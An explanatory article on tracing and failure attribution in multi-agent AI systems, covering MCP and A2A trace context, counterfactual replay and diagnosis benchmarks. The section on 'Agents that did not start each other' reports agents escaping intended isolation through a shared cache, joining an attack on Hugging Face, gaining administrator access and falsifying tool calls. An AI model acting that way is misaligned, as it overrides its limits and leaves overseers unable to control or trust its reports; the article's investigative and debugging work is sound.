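Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages have a field called `_meta` for additional information. A final proposal, SEP-414, documents how to put `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` there. HTTP headers alone would not be enough, because a client can also talk to an MCP server on the same machine through standard input and output, which have no headers. Most keys in `_meta` have a prefix based on a domain name. The proposal exempts these three because existing software, including MCP's C# library, already used the unprefixed names, and a second spelling would have broken the connection between traces.

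The proposal specifies names and formats for clients that send context, but it does not require them to send any. DZone therefore overstates the requirement when it says that an agent's host must add the context to a tool call. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the convention among the minor changes in the version of 28 July 2026.

Developers who use MCP's official Ruby library have to connect the three keys to a tracing system themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* says only that the library passes the keys through unchanged. This doesn't support the claim in MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* that monitoring systems can now follow MCP traffic from end to end "with no glue code". Langfuse also says that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default and have to pass the context to link them. Claude Code's documentation describes an HTTP request header and doesn't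 mention `_meta`, so a server that reads only `_meta` may miss the context.

The July version also changed the protocol so that if the stream carrying a response breaks, the client has to send the request again as a new one, with a new request identifier. If the policy checker were an MCP server and had already started work, it might check the policy twice, and a reader couldn't tell from the request identifiers that both checks came from the same decision. Trace context would link the two checks if the client sent it with both requests.

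The Agent Client Protocol, another standard that sends its messages through standard input and output, has a proposal to reserve the same three keys.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* leaves more undefined. It says that the protocol handles tracing by following established enterprise practices. It also lists "opaque execution" as a principle, meaning agents can work together without sharing their plans, internal thoughts or tools.

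A2A requests can travel over HTTP, so ordinary HTTP instrumentation can carry the trace context. Openlayer, a vendor of monitoring tools, says that this happens automatically with the Python and JavaScript libraries for A2A, and that the spans from both agents then share a trace identifier. Both agents need tracing for this to work, and they have to export their spans to the same place for the joined trace to be visible.

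Two "traceability" extensions to A2A send information in opposite directions. In the one that Google's *A2A Extensions* describes, the agent that did the work returns a list of its steps, each a call to a tool or to another agent. If the agent it called also supports the extension, that agent's steps can be nested inside the list. Aion's extension sends trace headers forward with the request and advises servers not to return trace data in their responses. This depends on both sides sharing a monitoring system. Google's extension doesn't need one, but the caller has to trust the list that the other agent returns.

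### Where the lineage breaks

A service that drops the context leaves a visible gap in the trace, but a service that forwards the context without recording its own span can make the trace misleading. Suppose the support agent calls the policy checker, which calls a translation agent. If the policy checker only forwards `traceparent`, the translation agent's span attaches directly to the support agent's call. The trace then looks complete but shows the support agent, not the policy checker, starting the translation.

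A crash can lose the span of a parent that did exist. A program normally exports a span after the span ends, so a parent's span usually arrives later than its children's. In the earlier example, the refund agent's process died just after replying. The spans for M2 and the policy search had already reached the monitoring system, but the span for their parent, the subagent, never did. Their parent fields therefore contain an identifier, 0004, that matches no recorded span. The trace identifier still shows which run they belonged to.

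**Queued and resumed work.** If the support agent puts its policy question in a queue and another process picks it up an hour later, no open request connects the two. The program that queues the question has to store the trace context with it. The worker can then make its span a child of the original span, which produces a trace more than an hour long, or start a new trace that links back to the first. With tail sampling, the monitoring system may have already decided whether to keep the first trace before the worker starts.

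Claude Code stores the trace context when a hook defers a tool call, for example until somebody approves it. When the session resumes and the tool runs, its spans join the trace of the turn that deferred it. Sequence numbers are less reliable for ordering events after a session resumes, because each new process restarts them at zero even though the session keeps its identifier. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first.

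**Shared memory and files.** Suppose one agent saves a note that refunds end after 14 days, and another reads it a week later. The first agent did not call the second, so it had no request in which to send context. The writer's harness could save its trace and span identifiers with the note, and the reader's harness could add a link to them, but both harnesses would have to support this. A kernel-level recorder such as Agent-Warden can connect the writer and reader of a file on one machine, but not when the memory is a database on someone else's server.

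**Different organisations.** If an outside company runs the policy checker, it may accept the shop's trace identifier but keep all its spans to itself. The shop's trace then shows the call but no spans beneath it. The identifiers match, so the two could compare records after a dispute, but only if both have kept them. Some organisations may prefer this separation. Langfuse recommends separate traces where different teams manage the client and server and need clear boundaries. Sending context to another company also creates a privacy risk, particularly if `baggage` contains a customer number.

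### Agents that did not start each other

Parent fields and trace context both link the agent that sends a request to the agent that handles it. But agents can also influence each other when neither started the other. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software cache, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The test had started all of them, so their parent fields would not have shown which agents had influenced which.

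Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed those connections for METR during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied two main records:

- a copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million cache entries that the investigators pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long

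The investigators used the transcripts to match messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. They could then see how an agent reasoned and what it did after receiving a message. Many messages included the names of their sender and recipient, but the agents had chosen these names themselves. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

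The transcripts didn't include the times of individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

The investigators also used the matching to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators found the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack in this set, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found 6. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, chosen by searching for the board's address. After trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators concluded that agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Without this check, they might have based their account on a minority of the activity.

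The clearest evidence of influence concerns an agent called PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). It received notes from the agent that had started the board, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received an assignment from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. Some of the 9 might also have done the same work without the assignment.

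The evidence for other connections comes from an agent's own reasoning. One agent's chain of thought mentioned having to report to "MARB", so the investigators thought it had probably received its task from an agent called MARB051. They had left OpenAI's premises and could not check. An agent can also misjudge its own influence. The agent that started the main board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but the investigators believed that it had inspired the others.

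The timing also suggests that news of a breakthrough drew agents into the attack. After one agent confirmed the breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. However, about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and many had similar tasks. Copies of one model can make the same choice independently, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence of influence here than it would be among people.

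Several gaps in the records remained:

- Agents also communicated through other channels, which the investigators believed carried a small minority of the messages.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Overall, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.
- At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. Those the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
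- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages but could not exclude it.

There was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The agents doing the reading made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

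The investigators could not tell whether PHASEONE[big] had worked out one important technique itself or had mostly assembled it from other agents' results. They also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Rerunning an agent without a particular message might have helped answer these questions, but they could not do this for most of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident.

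## Why a subagent was started and which step caused a failure

Unlike METR's investigators, a shop that still has its model, prompts and saved tool results can rerun its agents with one thing changed. In the refund case, these reruns may help show why the support agent started the policy checker and which step led to the wrong refusal, neither of which can be determined from the span tree.

### Three records of one delegation

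"Why was this subagent started?" can mean what task it received, what reason its parent agent gave, or what input caused the parent to delegate. Each of these has its own record. The example entries below are invented.

| Record | Example for the policy checker | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Check whether our refund policy covers an order that arrived 20 days ago." | Instrumented |
| Stated reason | "I need to know the refund period before I answer." | Declared |
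| Necessary input | M1 would not have requested a subagent without the line "Check the policy before every refund decision" in its prompt | Inferred |

The harness can copy the exact instruction into the trace because it passes that instruction to the subagent. This record is often the most useful one for debugging. If the instruction had been "Confirm that the 14-day limit applies", an engineer would look for the mistake in M1 instead of the policy search. But the instruction does not show why M1 wrote it. The reason could be a rule in M1's prompt, a question from the customer about the policy, or caution that M1 learned in training.

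M1's reasoning can include a reason for starting the subagent, and the tool that starts subagents can require one in a `reason` argument. A stated reason may not be the real one.

Only an experiment can identify which input was necessary for M1 to request a subagent. A team would run M1 with the line about checking the policy in 20 trials and without it in another 20, then compare how often M1 requests a subagent. The harness can stop each trial as soon as M1 replies, so no subagent starts and no tool runs. At the prices used earlier, the 40 trials would cost $0.40.

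Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a trace can hold the instruction and the stated reason if the team turns on content capture. The instruction is part of M2's input, and the reason is a `reason` argument in M1's output. A tool that only observes a run can't supply the necessary input. After the trials, the team could attach the result to the trace as an evaluation event. Other software would not recognize the score as a difference between two rates, so the team would have to state this in the event's explanation.

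### Rerunning the refund with another policy

Counterfactual replay restores a run to a recorded point, changes one item and lets the agents continue. An outcome depends causally on that item if changing it makes the outcome more or less likely.

Suppose the shop can restore the run to the moment when the policy search returned. An engineer does this 40 times. In 20 replays the search result is the superseded policy, as in the original run, and in the other 20 it is the current one. M3 and M4 run afresh each time. M4 refuses the refund in 18 of the 20 replays with the superseded policy and in 3 of the 20 with the current policy:

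```
effect          =  18/20 − 3/20  =  0.90 − 0.15  =  0.75

standard error  =  √( 0.90 × 0.10 / 20  +  0.15 × 0.85 / 20 )  ≈  0.10
```

The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary if the engineer repeated the whole experiment. The approximate 95 per cent range for the difference is 0.55 to 0.95, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The superseded policy made a refusal much more likely.

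The customer who complained might still have been refused under the current policy, since M4 sometimes refused under it too. If M4 never refuses a refund under the current policy that it would have granted under the old one, then about 0.15 of the 0.90, or one refusal in six, would have happened anyway. The manager can be fairly confident, but not certain, that the old policy caused this customer's refusal.

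The engineer has to repeat the replays because models usually choose their words partly at random. M4 granted the refund in 2 of the 20 replays in which the engineer changed nothing. Suppose the engineer had instead made one harmless change at each of the run's six model and tool calls and replayed each change once. If each replay has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a grant, the chance that at least one harmless change looks like a repair is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent.

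The 20 replays with the superseded policy guard against this error, as a placebo group does in a drug trial. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose failures, uses the same idea. It compares each changed action with a replay of the original, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

The engineer also has to decide which steps to rerun. M4 receives the subagent's message about the policy, not the policy itself. If the engineer had changed the policy but kept M3's old message, M4 would have received the same input as before, and the replay would not have tested the policy change. To test the message on its own, the engineer can start the replay at M4 and replace only the message.

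### Dates, live tools and missing state

For the comparison to work, the two groups of replays must differ only in the policy, with the same model version, settings, prompts, order record and date. The date is easy to forget. If the engineer runs the replays two weeks later and the harness puts today's date in the prompt, the order is 34 days old. The current policy then also requires a refusal, so the replays no longer show the effect of the policy change.

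Tools that act on the world are harder to replay. A replay that ends in a grant may call the payment tool and send real money, so the engineer needs a simulated version of that tool. A tool that only reads data can also return something new if, for example, a colleague has since corrected the policy database. The engineer can avoid both problems by reusing saved results from the original run, but only for calls that the agent repeats exactly. With the current policy in its input, M3 might generate a second search call that the original run never made, and that call would have no saved result.

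A log may also omit something that affected the run, such as a login session or a file left by an earlier task. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* uses AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps, to examine this hidden state, randomness, and the tests that decide whether a run succeeded. Hosted models also make replay harder, because a provider can retire a model version or reject encrypted reasoning after an edit to earlier messages.

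### When a failure has several causes

Changing one thing at a time can fail when a run contains more than one fault. Suppose the order record had also been wrong and gave a delivery date 40 days ago. The order would then be too old under either policy, and the refusal rates might be:

| | Superseded policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right delivery date | 0.90 | 0.15 |

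Correcting only the policy or only the date doesn't prevent the failure, so an engineer who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither caused it. The opposite mistake occurs when a failure happens only if two faults are both present. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each appears to be the whole cause.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles both cases. It averages the effect of correcting a fault over every possible order of corrections. Correcting the policy first has an effect of 0, and then correcting the date has an effect of 0.75. Correcting the date first reverses these effects. Each fault therefore gets (0 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.375.

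*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, resamples a step, measures the shift in outcomes and can estimate Shapley values. Replaying from an early step also reruns all the later steps, which may be the real source of a changed outcome, and the tool has a rule for handling this. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes, so it doesn't show how the tool performs on ordinary failures.

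Exact Shapley values soon become expensive to compute. Each of the refund's six model and tool calls can be corrected or left as it was, which gives 64 combinations, and replaying each combination 20 times would take 1,280 reruns. Testing the policy alone took 40 partial reruns and cost $1.00 at the earlier prices, about 24 times as much as the original run.

### Models that read the log

Because replay is slow and expensive, most failure-attribution methods estimate from the log what a replay would show. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) rejects this approach and works towards a reporting standard. The results of log-only methods give some support to its position.

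*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task that most later work uses. A mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. When a run has several, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

In the refund case, M2 made the decisive error if a better search would have found the current policy. M1 could also have prevented the refusal by telling the subagent to check the document's date. A replay with that instruction added could confirm that it would have worked, but a person would have to decide whether leaving it out was a mistake.

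Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and the remaining failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of agents that browse the web and handle files. Three experts labelled the responsible agent, the step and the reason, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion. The definition is counterfactual, but the experts chose the labels by reading the logs, so a high score means agreement with the experts.

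The researchers had GPT-4o find the errors in three ways:

- read the whole log at once
- read one step at a time and stop at the first decisive mistake
- choose the half of the log that contains the mistake, then divide that half again until one step remains

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, with 53.5 per cent correct on average, while reading step by step was best for finding the step that caused it, with only 14.2 per cent correct. On logs from the generated systems, which have at most 10 steps, random guessing found the right step 19 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for reading the whole log. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

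Step-by-step reading used about 88,000 tokens per Magentic-One failure, compared with 17,000 for a single reading. If these were all input tokens at the token price in the refund example, a diagnosis would cost about $0.18 with step-by-step reading and $0.03 with a single reading.

The methods were more useful for counting failures across many runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. A team deciding which agent to improve first could use these counts even though many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

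### TRAIL and the problem of its labels

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025) sets a task closer to the work of reading traces in an observability tool. The benchmark has 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 1,987 spans. Some traces come from a multi-agent system answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the others from a single agent fixing software problems from SWE-bench. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, assigning each to a span and one of more than 20 categories. Labelling a trace took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $12.66.

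TRAIL requires a model to find every error, including minor ones that did not affect the result. A good score therefore shows that a model can find errors, but doesn't show that it can identify which one caused a failure. TRAIL also has no separate score for naming the responsible agent. Its main measure, joint accuracy, requires both the correct span and the correct category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the eight models tested, with 18.3 per cent on the GAIA traces and 5.0 per cent on the SWE-bench ones.

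The length of the traces was part of the difficulty. The average SWE-bench trace had about 617,000 tokens, and reading it once would cost $1.23 at the refund's input price. Three models could not process the SWE-bench traces.

The best 2026 results come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026). The team works for Deepchecks and tested the company's own framework. The framework has GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, passes failures up the tree, and adds checks on each agent's work as a whole. Joint accuracy was 61.6 per cent on GAIA and 63.8 per cent on SWE-bench. Dividing the trace into small questions clearly helped, since GPT-5.4 scored 14.6 and 1.4 per cent when it read each trace in one go.

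Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a label, so errors the framework misses do not lower the score. They also found faults in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, an agent called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments at four consecutive steps. The annotators placed the error on the tool's span in two of those steps and on the model's span in the other two, so a method that consistently chose either span would miss two of the four labels.

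### AgenTracer's repaired and planted failures

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on automatic labels instead of expert ones. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and labelled more than 2,000 of them using two methods.

For a failed run, a model that knew the right answer went through the steps in order. At each step, it proposed a small correction and the system ran again from there. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled the decisive error. For a successful run, the program corrupted a randomly chosen step and ran the rest, a technique called fault injection. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was labeled the decisive error.

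The team then trained Qwen3-8B to name the agent and step, with this reward for each correctly formatted answer:

```
reward  =  0.5 × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0)
        +  0.5 × exp( −(predicted step − true step)² / 2 )
```

An answer that names the right agent and step scores 1. If the agent is right, the answer scores about 0.80 when the step is off by one and about 0.57 when it is off by two. The model can therefore learn from answers that are nearly right.

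On Who&When, the trained model identified the right agent in 64 to 70 per cent of cases. It identified the right step in about 21 per cent of the Magentic-One failures and 37 per cent of the failures in generated systems, or 43 per cent when it was given the correct answer to the task. It usually beat much larger models, though on the generated systems without the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better at identifying steps and DeepSeek-R1 at identifying agents. Training used a server with eight H100 processors, but each diagnosis afterwards takes the 8-billion-parameter model only one pass through the log.

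The published algorithm runs each correction once and stops at the first success, so it can label an early step as the error because a rerun happened to succeed. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 10 per cent of the time and the real error is at step 10, the chance that one of the nine earlier steps gets the label through luck is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. Repeating each replay would reduce this problem. The corrections may also contain part of the answer, since the model proposing them knows it, although it is instructed not to reveal the full solution. This would also bias the labels towards early steps.

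Fault injection gives a more certain label of which step caused a failure, provided the run would not have failed anyway. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults at the boundaries between an agent and its tools, its model or other agents, and records them separately from the trace. When the injector sends a call to the wrong tool, that tool has to behave differently from the right one so that the fault has a real effect.

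### The 2026 scores on Who&When

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that their method, DeFA, got the best scores among eight methods that they ran on all 184 failures. DeFA first builds a graph of how steps used earlier content. A program uses rules to draw some links, such as the one between a tool request and its result, and a model infers others by reading the text. DeFA then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and has a model choose the decisive step.

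In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives a count of five shared films instead of six. The table from step 12 includes the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA traces the error to the comparison at step 16, as the experts did.

The 2025 rows in this table give ranges because those papers report separate results for the generated and Magentic-One failures, with and without the task's correct answer. The 2026 rows combine all the failures.

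| Method | Model reading the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once (2025) | GPT-4o | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64–70% | 21–43% |
| Whole log at once (2026) | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA (2026) | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Deng and colleagues did not include AgenTracer in their comparison. The percentages in AgenTracer's paper imply 126 generated failures and 58 Magentic-One failures, which would give it a combined step accuracy of 32 to 36 per cent. DeFA is well ahead of that but still gets the step wrong almost half the time. It also costs more than a single reading because it calls a model several times for each part of a long log. In the final call, the model is asked to judge whether a correct action would have changed the outcome, but DeFA never runs the corrected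 action to check.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activations instead of its written judgement. An open model reads the log, and a small trained network scores each step from the numbers inside that model. The paper reports step accuracy 5.65 percentage points higher than its strongest competitor's on the generated failures and 9.19 points higher on the Magentic-One failures. It also found that, before this training, the activations for the decisive step were much like those for neighbouring steps, which may help to explain why the task is hard.

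Scores are much higher when researchers have planted the errors. Who&When Pro replays the start of a successful run and then injects an error. Given the whole log, GLM-5.2 found the right step 69.7 per cent of the time on 300 text-based runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9 per cent on the original Who&When. DeFA scored 80.3 per cent on the Pro runs and 52.7 per cent on the original. Planted errors may stand out more than natural ones, the original labels may contain more mistakes, or the Pro runs may be easier in other ways. Whatever the reason, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a method will work on failures in a company's own agent runs.

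ReplayRCA avoids labels by crediting a diagnosis if the change it suggests works when the run is replayed. This suits a team that wants to repair its agent. But a change can prevent a failure without correcting its earliest cause, so a good score doesn't mean that the method has found that cause.

### A causal graph without a model

*AgentTrace* (Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, 2026) describes the most accurate method, a program that builds a graph from the log and ranks the steps in it without using a language model. It is a separate project from AlSayyad and colleagues' logging format of the same name.

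The graph has three kinds of link. Sequential links join consecutive actions by the same agent, communication links join the sending and receipt of a message, and data links join a step that produces a value to one that uses it. Starting from the step where the error appeared, the program follows the links backwards and collects every earlier step that it can reach. It then gives each step a score:

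```
score  =  0.70 × position  +  0.20 × structure  +  0.05 × content
       +  0.03 × flow      +  0.02 × confidence
```

The position group covers a step's place in the run and its distance from the error. The structure group covers how many links a step has and how many other steps it leads to. The remaining groups cover words such as "error" or "maybe", changes of agent, and stated confidence.

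The test set has 550 generated runs from ten fields, including customer service and law. Each run has 8 to 15 steps and one planted fault. The program ranked the faulty step first in 94.9 per cent of runs and took 0.12 seconds per run, compared with 68.5 per cent and 8.3 seconds for GPT-4. The comparison favours the program, since it used a 2023 version of GPT-4 told to reply with only a step number. Wang gives no separate score for naming the agent.

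Most of the links record order. Wang reports that 61 per cent are sequential links, 27 per cent are communication links and 12 per cent are data links. Runs have an average of 14.2 links, of which about 8.7 are sequential. Each field has four agents and runs have an average of 10.8 steps, so if all four agents act, at most about 6.8 links can join consecutive actions by the same agent. Some sequential links may therefore join steps by different agents merely because one came after the other.

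Even a data link shows what a step used without showing whether the step depended on it. In the refund run, this graph would add the link from M3's message to M4, which the span tree lacks. But following the links back from M4 would reach all five earlier model and tool calls, so the graph would rule out none of them. Someone would also have to mark M4 as wrong for the program, because no span in that run records an error.

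Because so few steps are ruled out, the program's accuracy depends mostly on the ranking, and the ranking's accuracy comes mostly from position. Ranking by position alone finds the fault in 87.3 per cent of the runs, while ranking by structure alone finds it in 34.5 per cent. The program may therefore have learned where the faults tend to be. The generator planted 60 per cent of them at step 2 or 3, and Wang chose the weights using another 50 runs, apparently from the same generator. Always guessing whichever of those two steps is more common would be right at least 30 per cent of the time. The paper instead compares the program with always guessing the first step, which scored 3.6 per cent, and always guessing the step before the error, which scored 12.7 per cent.

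A preference for early steps can't be the whole explanation, though. No fixed guess between steps 2 and 3 could be right more than 60 per cent of the time, and the program also found 92.7 per cent of the faults at step 7 or later.

The published formula makes the result harder to explain. The position score is the average of four numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1: the step's place counted from the start, its place counted from the end, its depth in the graph and its distance from the error. The first two always add up to 1. In a simple chain the other two do as well. For a chain of five steps with the error at the end:

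| Step | From the start | From the end | Depth | Distance from error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Every step in the chain gets 0.50, so position can't distinguish them. Scores can differ in a graph with branches, but the formula still doesn't generally favor early steps. Either the code works differently from the formula, or something about the shape of the generated graphs reveals where the fault was planted. Wang has published the code and the runs, so other researchers can check these explanations. They could also plant faults evenly across all steps without changing the weights, or run the program on Who&When.

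Wang argues that early steps matter more in real systems too, because later agents build on early plans. That is plausible, but Wang tests only generated runs with a single cause of failure and an accurate log, and leaves production traces and failures with several simultaneous causes to future work. Even among these runs, 12 of the program's 28 mistakes involved more than one plausible cause.

### No benchmark for the whole chain

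Each of these benchmarks tests part of what the manager wants to know. The task is to identify one agent and one step in Who&When, faulty spans in TRAIL, and a planted fault in Wang's generated runs. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks and datasets by a fixed rule and found none that evaluates the complete provenance chain, from the evidence an agent received to the final outcome. Such a benchmark may exist outside their catalogue.

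In the refund case, a method tested on the whole chain would have to identify the superseded document, the search that returned it, the message that passed the rule to M4, and the agent that requested the check. It would also have to determine whether the refusal depended on each of these. The benchmark's makers would need to replay the run repeatedly to know the right answers.
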